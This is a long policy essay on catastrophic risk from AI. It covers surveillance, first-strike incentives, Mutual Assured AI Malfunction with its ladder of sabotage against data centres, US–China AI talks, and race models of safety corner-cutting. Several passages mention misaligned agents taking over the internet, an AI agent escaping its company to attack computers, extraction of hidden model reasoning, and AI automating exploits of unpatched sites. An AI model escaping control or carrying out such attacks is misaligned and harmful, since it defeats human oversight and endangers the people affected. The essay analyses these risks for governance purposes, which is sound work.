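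OpenAI has responded by making it harder to extract a model's hidden reasoning, the intermediate steps it generates before answering. In the company's own tests, one kind of attack succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Protecting the hidden reasoning is unlikely to stop copying altogether. In another OpenAI experiment, a model trained on what ordinary users can see sometimes did better than one trained on the full hidden reasoning.

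Monitoring hosted models can also fail when attackers use someone else's account. An Odia-language article by ETV Bharat from November 2026 summarizes findings by Google's security analysts, who saw criminals break into cloud accounts and use the victims' AI allowance, in which case a check on the customer would find only the victim. The analysts also found a server where AI compared web software before and after a security update, worked out what the update had fixed, and attacked sites that had not installed it, all without human help.

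But even an attacker with a private model has to act on the outside world. The analysts said that defenders catch automated attack tools by the traces they still leave in network traffic and code, but expect later tools to be harder to detect. Someone making a pathogen may also have to order DNA and equipment from suppliers who check their customers.

### Whether prediction works

Predictive policing uses data on past crimes to estimate where crimes are likely to happen or who is likely to commit them. Traditional systems are narrow, meaning that developers build each one for a single task, such as estimating whether someone will reoffend. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a preprint on British policing, points out that developers can compare a narrow system's predictions with what happened, to calculate its error rate and check whether it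 makes more mistakes about some ethnic groups.

The predictions can still be poor, because criminal justice data often reflects past inequality and a system trained on it can repeat or amplify that inequality. But researchers can at least detect this problem. General-purpose AI, by contrast, can write an assessment of almost anyone, often without an agreed standard for what counts as correct. Relins and Birks therefore recommend that police pause operational use of general-purpose AI until adequate evidence shows that it is safe.

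The High-tech Panopticon would probably depend on general-purpose AI, since it has to interpret nearly everything people do. It would have few examples to learn from, because hardly anyone has ever tried to devastate civilization. To be 95 per cent confident that the system misses no more than one plotter in a hundred, testers would have to try it on about 300 real plotters and find that it caught them all. False alarms are much easier to measure, since testers could run the system on innocent volunteers. A government might therefore know how often the system flags innocent people but have to guess how many attackers it misses.

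Actors could play plotters in a test, but they might not behave like real plotters, who would try to avoid detection. Relins and Birks also doubt that human review is a reliable safeguard, because general-purpose AI can give fluent and persuasive explanations for wrong conclusions. An officer who believes the explanation will repeat the system's mistake instead of correcting it.

Supporters of the Panopticon could reply that it only needs to detect crimes in preparation, not predict them. Recognizing that someone is assembling a bomb is easier than guessing from their background that they might build one in a few years. This is a good reply for "easy nukes", where glass, metal and a battery in a particular arrangement would be an obvious sign. It is weaker for biology and cybersecurity, where the same actions can be part of research, defence or an attack.

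### Rights, speech and targeted monitoring

General surveillance also treats everyone as a suspect. *Big Data* (2015) warns that predictive policing and security agencies' mass data collection call the presumption of innocence into question. Bostrom answers that even people who distrust surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if it were necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

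For now, people have to judge that trade-off without having seen any such destruction. *Informing research priorities for distributed acoustic sensing* describes a citizens' panel on a technology that uses fibre-optic cables to detect vibrations.

Members of the 2026 panel questioned whether better crime control could justify violating people's rights, although some saw benefits for vulnerable groups. They were discussing ordinary crime, so their answers do not show what people would accept after a catastrophe.

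Another objection is that people who know they are being recorded become careful about what they say. Bostrom accepts that they might become blander and more conventional. Helbing (2013), in *From Technology-Driven Society to Socially Oriented Technology*, asks whether surveillance would lead to self-censorship and discrimination against intellectuals and minorities, just when society needs their ideas. Such fears would be reasonable, since AI surveillance already gives states more power over their citizens (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*).

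Bostrom replies that his argument supports only the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, such as destroying a city. It gives no reason to police opinions. But the tag would also record opinions, and people might censor themselves unless they trusted the authorities to ignore what they said, or a privacy-preserving design to filter it out.

Targeted monitoring would avoid much of this if it worked as well as monitoring everyone. Suppose that making a pathogen requires equipment or skills that only three million people have, and that plotters are as rare among them as in the rest of the population. A system as accurate as the one in the earlier example would wrongly flag about 300 people instead of 800,000. It would still flag about a hundred innocent people for every plotter, but investigators could speak to each of them. If there were three plotters among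 the three million, the system would have a 97 per cent chance of catching them all.

This works only while an attacker needs something that few people have. Bostrom suggests background and customer checks for biotechnology. He also supports better tracking of materials and equipment, monitoring of scientists in laboratories and better systems for whistleblowers, but he regards all of these as partial protection.

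The case for targeted monitoring is currently stronger than the case for general surveillance in AI-assisted biology, because attackers still need materials and practical skill. Cyberattacks face fewer physical obstacles, but those seen so far have fallen well short of devastating civilization. General surveillance would make most sense if the ingredients for mass destruction were widely available and it took many separate attacks to devastate civilization. If the ingredients were widely available but one attack was enough, even a system that caught 99 per cent of plotters would probably fail.

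## First-strike incentives, deterrence and global governance

The danger in a Type-2a vulnerability is that one government attacks another, which even perfect domestic policing would not prevent. Advanced AI could create a reason to attack in two ways. It could expose a rival's nuclear forces, so that a disabling strike looked possible, or it could put one state on course for such a large and lasting advantage that others would attack to stop that state.

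### Exposing nuclear forces

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, list several ways AI might stop a nuclear power from retaliating after an attack. It might make the ocean "transparent" by locating missile submarines, or find mobile launchers on land. It might also help design a missile defence good enough to stop the missiles that survived a first strike, or generate deceptions so elaborate that a government could not tell what its rival was doing.

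The paper offers no evidence that any existing system can do these things. An attacker would have to find every submarine at about the same time, because a single survivor could destroy dozens of cities. If a state has ten submarines at sea and its rival has an independent 90 per cent chance of locating each one, the rival has only a 35 per cent chance of locating all ten. At 99 per cent per submarine, that chance rises to 90 per cent. The chances might not be independent, though, since a method that finds one quiet submarine would probably find others of the same design.

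A government can also fear an ability that its rival does not have, because it cannot easily check whether its submarines are still hidden, and a rival that had learned to track them would keep quiet about it. It might then fall back on older ways of protecting its weapons, but Bostrom points out that these have drawbacks. The United States once kept nuclear bombers in the air around the clock, which was expensive and made accidental or unauthorized attacks more likely. Hardened silos can protect a missile force if it is large enough, but a force that large could also be used to strike first. The road-mobile launchers that the Soviet Union deployed in 1985 were more stabilizing, but AI might make it possible to track those too.

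### When striking first beats waiting

A simple game shows how fear alone can start a war. States A and B each decide whether to strike or wait, and both prefer peace. Peace is worth 0, a state that strikes first loses 10, and a state that is struck first loses 100. If both decide to strike, each has an even chance of striking first, so each expects to lose 55.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
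| A waits | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −100, B: −10 |
| A strikes | A: −10, B: −100 | A: −55, B: −55 |

Let *p* be the probability, in A's view, that B will strike. Let *f* be the loss from striking first and *l* the loss from being struck. Waiting costs A an average of *pl*, while striking costs (1 − *p*)*f* + *p*(*f* + *l*)/2. Striking is therefore the better choice when

*p* > 2*f* / (*f* + *l*)

With these numbers the threshold is 20/110, or about 18 per cent. A secure second-strike force raises the threshold by making *f* larger. If the victim could still retaliate, the first striker might lose 90 instead of 10, and the threshold would be about 95 per cent. Technology that exposes the submarines lowers the threshold again, even if neither government has become more hostile.

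Fear of an attack can also make one more likely. Suppose A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that B's leaders are aggressive and will attack regardless. That is below the 18 per cent threshold for striking first, so A waits. But A knows that B's leaders are making the same calculation about A. If A thinks there is also a 10 per cent chance that peaceful leaders in B would panic and attack, the total risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent. A then strikes, even though B's leaders are probably peaceful.

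The loss *f* should cover everything that makes leaders reluctant to attack, including horror at killing millions of people. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1949, when only it had nuclear weapons, which suggests that a purely military calculation would set *f* too low.

If a first strike brought a net gain, *f* would be negative, and a state would do better to strike even if its rival were certain to wait. Hotlines, inspections and hidden submarines may be enough for states that are only afraid of each other, because each can step back once it sees that the other is not about to attack. A state that expects to gain from war needs a different reason to hold back, such as the prospect of defeat.

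### A lasting advantage for one state

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage from AI. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its rivals by non-nuclear means, for instance by wrecking their infrastructure with a cyberweapon, but the rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would not face even nuclear retaliation, and its rivals' fate would depend on what it wanted.

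They think the most likely route to a monopoly is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made AI research only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year. A superintelligent system could then speed up every kind of weapons research at once.

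A rival has reason to fear such a project whether it succeeds or fails. If the developers keep control of the system, their government may dominate everyone else. If they lose control, the system may threaten every country. Let *q* be the probability that the project ends in one of these ways, *L* the loss to the rival, *w* the probability that sabotage would prevent it, and *c* the cost of sabotage, including any retaliation. Sabotage beats waiting when

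*wqL* > *c*

If *q* is 20 per cent, *w* is 50 per cent and *L* is 100, the rival gains from sabotage as long as it costs less than 10. If the rival expects better defences to cut *w* to 10 per cent next year, and so reduce the benefit of sabotage from 10 to 2, it has a strong reason to act now.

Governments have considered this kind of attack before. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Preventive attacks have been more common against countries that could not hit back as hard. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States has attacked Iran's nuclear programme. This history supports the idea that states will attack a dangerous project, but it offers much less support when the project belongs to a nuclear power.

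### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think threats of sabotage could keep the peace. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. They compare MAIM to mutual assured destruction and say it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. MAIM can begin without a treaty if both sides understand that each can and will sabotage the other.

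The paper sets out an escalation ladder so that a rival can start with mild measures and each side can recognize what the other is doing. The last column of the table adds what the target would probably notice.

| Step | Examples | What the target notices |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' messages, devices and offices | Often nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, degrading training runs, making chips fail more often | Poor results that could be bad luck |
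| Overt sabotage | Deleting code, cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants | An obvious attack |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or their power plants | Destroyed buildings |
| Broader hostilities | Strikes on many data centres, threats against targets unrelated to AI | The start of a wider conflict |

This works only if rivals can see the project. Hendrycks and colleagues expect spies to provide much of the information, partly because companies protect themselves poorly. They also want states to open data centres to inspection, perhaps by an AI system that reports whether a site is following the rules without revealing its secrets.

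States also need to know what would provoke an attack. The clearest red line in the paper is a fully autonomous intelligence recursion. Running chatbots for the public should not count as crossing it, and a state that could not tell the two activities apart might destroy ordinary services by mistake.

Sabotage must also remain feasible. A government could try to put its data centres underground, but the paper estimates that construction would take three to five times as long and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Spies and hackers might still get in, and rivals could attack before the site was finished. The paper recommends agreements not to build such fortifications, modelled on the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. It also recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would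 kill fewer people.

Finally, a state must expect to benefit from holding back. Its ordinary data centres must be safe from attack, and it needs good evidence that its rival is holding back too. Hendrycks and colleagues intend the standoff to be temporary and to give states a reason to accept inspections and perhaps joint off-switches for their AI projects.

### Would the threat work?

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) summarizes and answers criticisms of MAIM from several research organizations. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), doubt that one state could get far enough ahead to dominate the others, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a short lead into a long one. If progress ran at ten times the normal speed, a six-month lead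 would equal five years of ordinary progress.

That is possible, but it assumes that research speeds up with the number of AI researchers, even if they have to share a limited supply of chips for experiments. Hendrycks and Khoja argue more convincingly that governments cannot base their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about automated research. A rival does not need to be sure that a monopoly is coming, since in the earlier example a 20 per cent chance was enough to justify sabotage.

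Wildeford, Delaney and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) question whether governments would see the danger in time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks. This shows that states would have some of the tools, but not that leaders would risk using them against a nuclear power. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures when Washington tightened its controls on AI chips in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. That looks more like a trade dispute than a response to a threat to national survival, although outsiders would not see any secret preparations for sabotage. The claim that MAIM is already in force remains unproven.

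Researchers also disagree about how fast a recursion would be. Abecassis argues that one could finish in days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months or years, and that states could set an earlier red line if necessary. But an earlier red line would be closer to ordinary AI research. People and AI systems already share that work, so inspectors would have to decide how much human involvement was enough, and developers could keep a few people in nominal charge.

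Critics also say that MAIM has no clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without them. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. One weakness of this comparison is that everyone can see when a power grid fails, while a recursion would happen inside a data centre, so rivals might disagree about whether anyone had crossed the line.

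Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, raise the most serious problem, which is that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop its project. The state loses the project if it stops, and loses no more if it carries on and a rival sabotages it. Abecassis makes a similar point. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race, since protecting the project would take money and time, and the threat of sabotage could steer its developers towards less dangerous methods.

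Suppose a state values success at 100 and would have to spend another 20 to finish the project. If sabotage has a 90 per cent chance of working, the state would be spending 20 for a one-in-ten chance of 100, an expected loss of 10. It does better to stop, even though the attack adds no punishment. If sabotage has only a 70 per cent chance of working, the state can expect to gain 10 by continuing. In this example, the threat deters only when sabotage is more than 80 per cent likely to work.

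Even very reliable sabotage might fail to deter a state if restraint is dangerous. If a state that stops still sees a 30 per cent chance that its rival will secretly reach a monopoly, and values that outcome at −100, its expected loss from stopping is 30. Carrying on would be better if the expected loss were only 10, provided that the state's own project would reduce the danger from the rival. Rehman and his colleagues are therefore right that the threat of sabotage is not enough by itself. Inspections would make stopping attractive, although Hendrycks and Khoja treat them as an improvement that could come later.

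Wildeford and Delaney also point out that victims of sabotage may not know who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja say this does not matter, because MAIM depends on disabling a project in advance, not on retaliating afterwards. They are right that an anonymous attack can still stop a training run, but hidden sabotage is a poor warning because developers who blame bad luck or faulty chips will try again. A state that wants to warn a rival therefore has to use methods the rival can recognize, which carry a greater risk of retaliation.

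Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive, and fear that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Jason Ross Arnold adds that sudden advances could catch states by surprise. Hendrycks and Khoja regard sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total power. They blame the risk of escalation on the race to superintelligence, which would frighten states whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. They expect that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals nor steal their models.

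The race would create much of the danger anyway, but advice to prepare more cyberattacks on data centres can add to it, since the target cannot know when its rival plans to use them. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends two things that conflict. It recommends that companies improve their security to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, but the same security would keep out the foreign spies that MAIM relies on, and Hendrycks and Khoja would take a heavily fortified project as evidence of hostile intentions. Inspections could ease this conflict by letting rivals check what companies were doing while the companies still protected their models.

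### An authority above the states

Bostrom's remedy is the global institution described earlier, which could disarm and inspect every state or keep an arsenal of its own. Besides nuclear weapons, he lists AI and swarms of killer drones among the technologies that might make such an institution necessary.

In the payoff table, the institution's arsenal would restore the heavy penalty for striking first, and it could do so even if submarines were easy to find. A cheating state might hide a few warheads, but these would be too few to destroy a large force spread over many countries, whereas the thousands built in an arms race might be enough. The institution would then hold the most powerful weapons in the world, which is itself a reason for states to refuse.

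The United States proposed something similar in 1946. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, called for an international authority to own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, license the others and carry out inspections. No state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working.

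The Soviet Union made the opposite proposal five days later. Andrei Gromyko wanted states to ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and agree on controls afterwards, and he insisted on keeping the veto. At the end of the year, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan was never adopted, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

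Each government asked the other to accept the more dangerous part of the transition. Under Baruch's plan, Soviet leaders would have had to let in foreign inspectors and give up their bomb project while the United States still had a monopoly. They also expected Washington to have most of the votes in the new authority. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have had to destroy their weapons without being able to check what the Soviet Union was building. Historians still disagree about whether either side expected the other to accept, but both had reason to refuse even if they preferred a world without nuclear weapons.

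An international authority for AI would face a similar problem. The leading state would have to give up its advantage before it could be sure that inspections worked, and the trailing state would have to stop while it was still behind. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the Baruch Plan to proposals for a "CERN for AI", an international project named after the European physics laboratory, but say policymakers have shown less interest in such a project than in a national project to win the race.

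Bostrom expects states to resist global governance even when they accept that a danger is real. During the Cold War, both superpowers knew they could destroy each other, and he thinks getting rid of most nuclear weapons could also have saved more than $10 trillion. Yet decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament. A greater danger might make states more willing to cooperate, but it could also increase the reward for cheating.

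Bostrom also notes that a single superpower could in theory stabilize a vulnerable world, if it were dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. He does not recommend this, and he leaves aside whether it would be legitimate. Such dominance would avoid the need for unanimous agreement that defeated the Baruch Plan.

A state that seeks that much power through AI gives its rivals an incentive to attack, and MAIM depends on that same incentive. Hendrycks and colleagues map the possible outcomes of an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence and conclude that the typical one is extreme escalation. This is a judgment, since they do not assign probabilities to the paths. A state might also become dominant slowly enough that no single step provoked an attack. Even then, the rest of the world would have to trust it not to use its position for other purposes.

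Better surveillance within each country is no substitute for either kind of authority. It could help governments fight bloodier wars and protect unpopular rulers from protests that might otherwise remove them from power. A government that watches everyone can also catch foreign spies and silence scientists who want to reveal a secret project. Its rivals would then know less about what it was building and might assume the worst, which would raise *p* in the payoff table.

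Bostrom allows that surveillance might help in one way, by making arms treaties easier to verify. A government that closely monitors its own laboratories could prove that they were obeying the rules, but only if it shared what it found, and a state preparing a first strike would not want to.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have taken a much smaller step. Their officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as candid and constructive. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington, and their governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are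 nearly identical except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.

A channel of this kind could prevent a war that starts with a misunderstanding. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, for example, the US government could quickly explain that it had not ordered the attack. Each side would then think the other less likely to be about to strike. The channel would not make submarines harder to find or a lasting advantage in AI less tempting.

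On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China were still establishing their channel for talks on AI. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) also quotes him as expecting the two countries to compare ways to test advanced models before release and keep humans in command. Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

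Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. He said competition between the two countries would not affect this agreement, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. In the same interview, he called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

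The Chinese account is less specific. According to the state news agency Xinhua, Xi said that the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The military agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance or what counts as a major operation.

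If both sides honoured it, the agreement would reduce the danger that automatic retaliation turns a minor clash into a war. An officer with a few minutes to decide might still approve whatever the machine recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on such recommendations in wartime unless governments define which decisions people must make. The agreement also would not stop leaders from deliberately ordering a first strike.

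Trump said after the summit that he and Xi had agreed to create some common safety mechanisms (TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*). In its statement, China's government promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for "strategic stability". Neither side has announced a limit on AI research or accepted inspections of its data centres. Trump has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. The governments scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November (UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*), and the presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

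## Changing incentives or imposing control in an AI race

The US–China dialogue leaves the AI companies in both countries free to race one another. A government that wants them to take more care can reduce what they gain by cutting corners, for example by making them pay for the harm they cause, or it can ban the conduct and check that they comply. Unlike a ban, changing the incentives still allows a company to cut corners if it is willing to pay.

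### When penalties after the harm are enough

In Bostrom's climate example, governments can punish polluters after the fact and do not need to watch everyone. This works if four conditions hold:

1. The harm builds up slowly enough for people to notice it and respond.
2. Investigators can trace it to the companies responsible.
3. Those companies can afford to pay.
4. Society can survive the harm done by companies that escape.

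Some harms from an AI race could meet all four, such as a gradual rise in fraud or a growing dependence on unreliable systems. If 100 firms each cause 1 per cent of the damage and regulators stop 90 of them, a tenth of the damage remains, which may be tolerable. But if each of the ten remaining firms has an independent 5 per cent chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, the chance that at least one will is 40 per cent.

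Penalties are also limited by what a company can pay. If a company gains *G* by cutting corners and has a probability *p* of getting caught and paying a penalty *F*, cutting corners is profitable when *G* is greater than *pF*. With a gain of $500 million and a 10 per cent chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed $5 billion to deter the company. A penalty cannot take more than the company has, so once the expected damage would bankrupt it, further damage costs it nothing.

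In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company worth a trillion dollars could in principle pay for that, but not for 1.2 billion deaths, Bostrom's threshold for devastation. Even at $1 million per life, the bill would be $1,200 trillion.

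Bostrom adds that more surveillance could be necessary if the harmful behaviour is very hard to observe. This may be true of AI, because a company can skip a safety test without anyone outside noticing. But as long as only a few companies can train the most capable models, inspectors need to watch only those companies, so universal surveillance is not required.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how far rival teams would cut their precautions to build the first powerful AI. The journal *AI and Society* published the model in 2016. It works as follows:

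1. There are *n* teams, and each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins and builds the AI.
4. The AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

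Enmity (*e*) is 0 when a team does not care who wins and 1 when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When *μ* is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it wins it is now *ε* more likely to cause a disaster, an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when

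*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

When each team knows only its own capability *c*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *c* / (*en* − *e* + 1), up to 1, so weaker teams take greater risks. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team always wins. It chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, again up to 1, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team. The second team could then overtake it only by taking so much extra risk that winning would not be worth it.

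The table shows the probability of disaster for several values.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of capability (*μ*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

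Less enmity always reduces the risk, and so does making capability more important. More teams usually increase it, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so loses less by gambling. The one exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. For example, with *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent.

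The effect of information is more surprising, since ignorance is the safest case in every row. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to hurry. Real developers publish test results and sell their models, so they know a good deal about one another. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A close race is dangerous in the model. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.05, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.05 and has a 95 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

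Transparency rules therefore help when they let companies check one another's precautions, but could make the race more dangerous if they reveal how capable unreleased systems are. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure *μ* or *e* for real companies. The model also assumes a single winner and that precautions always slow a team down. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests that teams may need some kinds of safety to build a system that works in the real world. For instance, customers have little use for an agent that ignores instructions. If so, competition would encourage those precautions, but not necessarily the ones that matter only in a rare catastrophe.

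### Adding a regulator

Another suggestion in the LessWrong discussion was to add a government regulator to the model. The next table shows this version for two teams, with *e* and *μ* both set to 1 and nobody knowing any team's capability.

| Change to the race | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A fine for missing precautions, up to a quarter of the value of winning | 25% |
| Liability for a disaster, equal to a third of the value of winning | 25% |
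| The same liability, but nobody can collect it | 50% |
| Shared gains that reduce enmity to 0.75 | 33% |
| A minimum safety level of 0.9, which both teams obey | 10% |
| The same minimum, which one team secretly breaks | About 20% |

The fine and the liability reduce the risk equally. Every team pays the fine in proportion to the precautions it skips, whether or not it wins. A regulator can collect the fine before any disaster, but has to know which precautions each team is skipping. Liability requires less inspection, but someone has to be able to collect the money after a disaster.

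The minimum safety level does best if both teams obey it. If one team cheats, its best choice is a safety level of about 0.75, which gives it a 64 per cent chance of winning. The overall risk then doubles to about 20 per cent, which is still much lower than with no rule.

### Comparing the tools

| Tool | What it changes for a developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Causing harm becomes more expensive | The harm may exceed what the company can pay |
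| Compulsory insurance | The company pays for risk in advance | Insurers have little data on rare catastrophes |
| Audits | Others are more likely to notice bad practice | The company may choose and pay the auditor |
| Conditional commitments | Restraint no longer means falling behind | Each company has to trust or check the others |
| Shared gains | Losing the race costs less | Rivals must agree on the shares |
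| Licences | A company that fails the standard cannot operate | Officials must be able to judge what is safe |
| Compute caps | Very large training runs become illegal | Better methods achieve more with the same chips |
| Market bans | Breaking the rules costs a company its customers | A company may not need that market |

The first five tools change incentives, leaving companies free to find the cheapest way to reduce a danger. This is useful when regulators know less than the companies do. The last three impose control, which makes more sense when a single lapse could cause irreversible harm, because a company that expects a large enough profit, or badly underestimates the danger, might accept any fine.

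The two kinds of tool often depend on each other. A company can ignore an audit's findings unless customers leave or a government can act on them. A licensing agency needs auditors to check whether companies meet the standard. Governments can also make insurance compulsory. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act requires nuclear power companies to carry insurance and to share the cost of a large accident among themselves. It also caps their total liability, so the public bears part of the risk of the worst accidents.

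Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging into joint projects. A merger lowers both enmity and the number of teams. But companies may not be free to do this, since cooperation between rivals is often suspect under competition law. Amodei writes that some useful kinds of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support.

### The Montreal Protocol

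The Montreal Protocol of 1987 combined incentives with control. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer. No single factory could have caused the damage, so the problem resembled a Type-2b vulnerability. The treaty limited how much each country could produce and use, and later amendments turned the limits into a near-complete phase-out.

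Members of the Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs, and in some products containing them, with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out could lose export markets and suppliers. Developing countries had an extra ten years to comply, and from the early 1990s a fund paid for much of their switch to other chemicals. Staying out became more expensive as more countries joined. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

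Enforcement did not have to be perfect. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising unexpectedly, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell. The violation probably delayed the recovery of the ozone layer, but there was time to find and stop it.

An AI agreement could copy parts of this design. Members could buy advanced AI services only from companies that followed the rules, share computing power with countries that joined, and refuse to sell chips to those that did not. But the CFC problem was easier because manufacturers could develop substitutes at a reasonable cost, scientists could detect cheating by measuring the air, and no violation could do irreversible damage in a day. An AI company has no obvious substitute for a more capable model, and a secret training run leaves no such trace. An AI agreement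 could therefore copy the trade measures more easily than it could tolerate late detection.

### What developers promised in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing dangerous capabilities. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

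In the race model, such a pledge reduces risk much more when there are two teams than when there are many. Suppose one team in the two-team race above convincingly promises a safety level of 0.9. Its rival can then win while taking less risk, so it chooses a safety level of about 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the total risk falls from 50 to about 20 per cent. With five teams, the careful team would have little chance of winning, and competition among the other four would mean that the risk fell only from 80 to about 75 per cent. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier. If he is right, and if OpenAI believed the original pledge and would have responded to it, Anthropic may have given up something useful.

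The new policy closely resembles how the leading team behaves when everyone's capability is known. That team takes precautions in proportion to its lead, so the policy offers the least protection in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

In July, employees of AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Skilled researchers are scarce, so a company has to take notice if they might leave, even though such a letter is not binding. Amodei describes a similar pressure in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top". His evidence is his own experience, and the pressure works only for practices that job candidates can see and care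 about.

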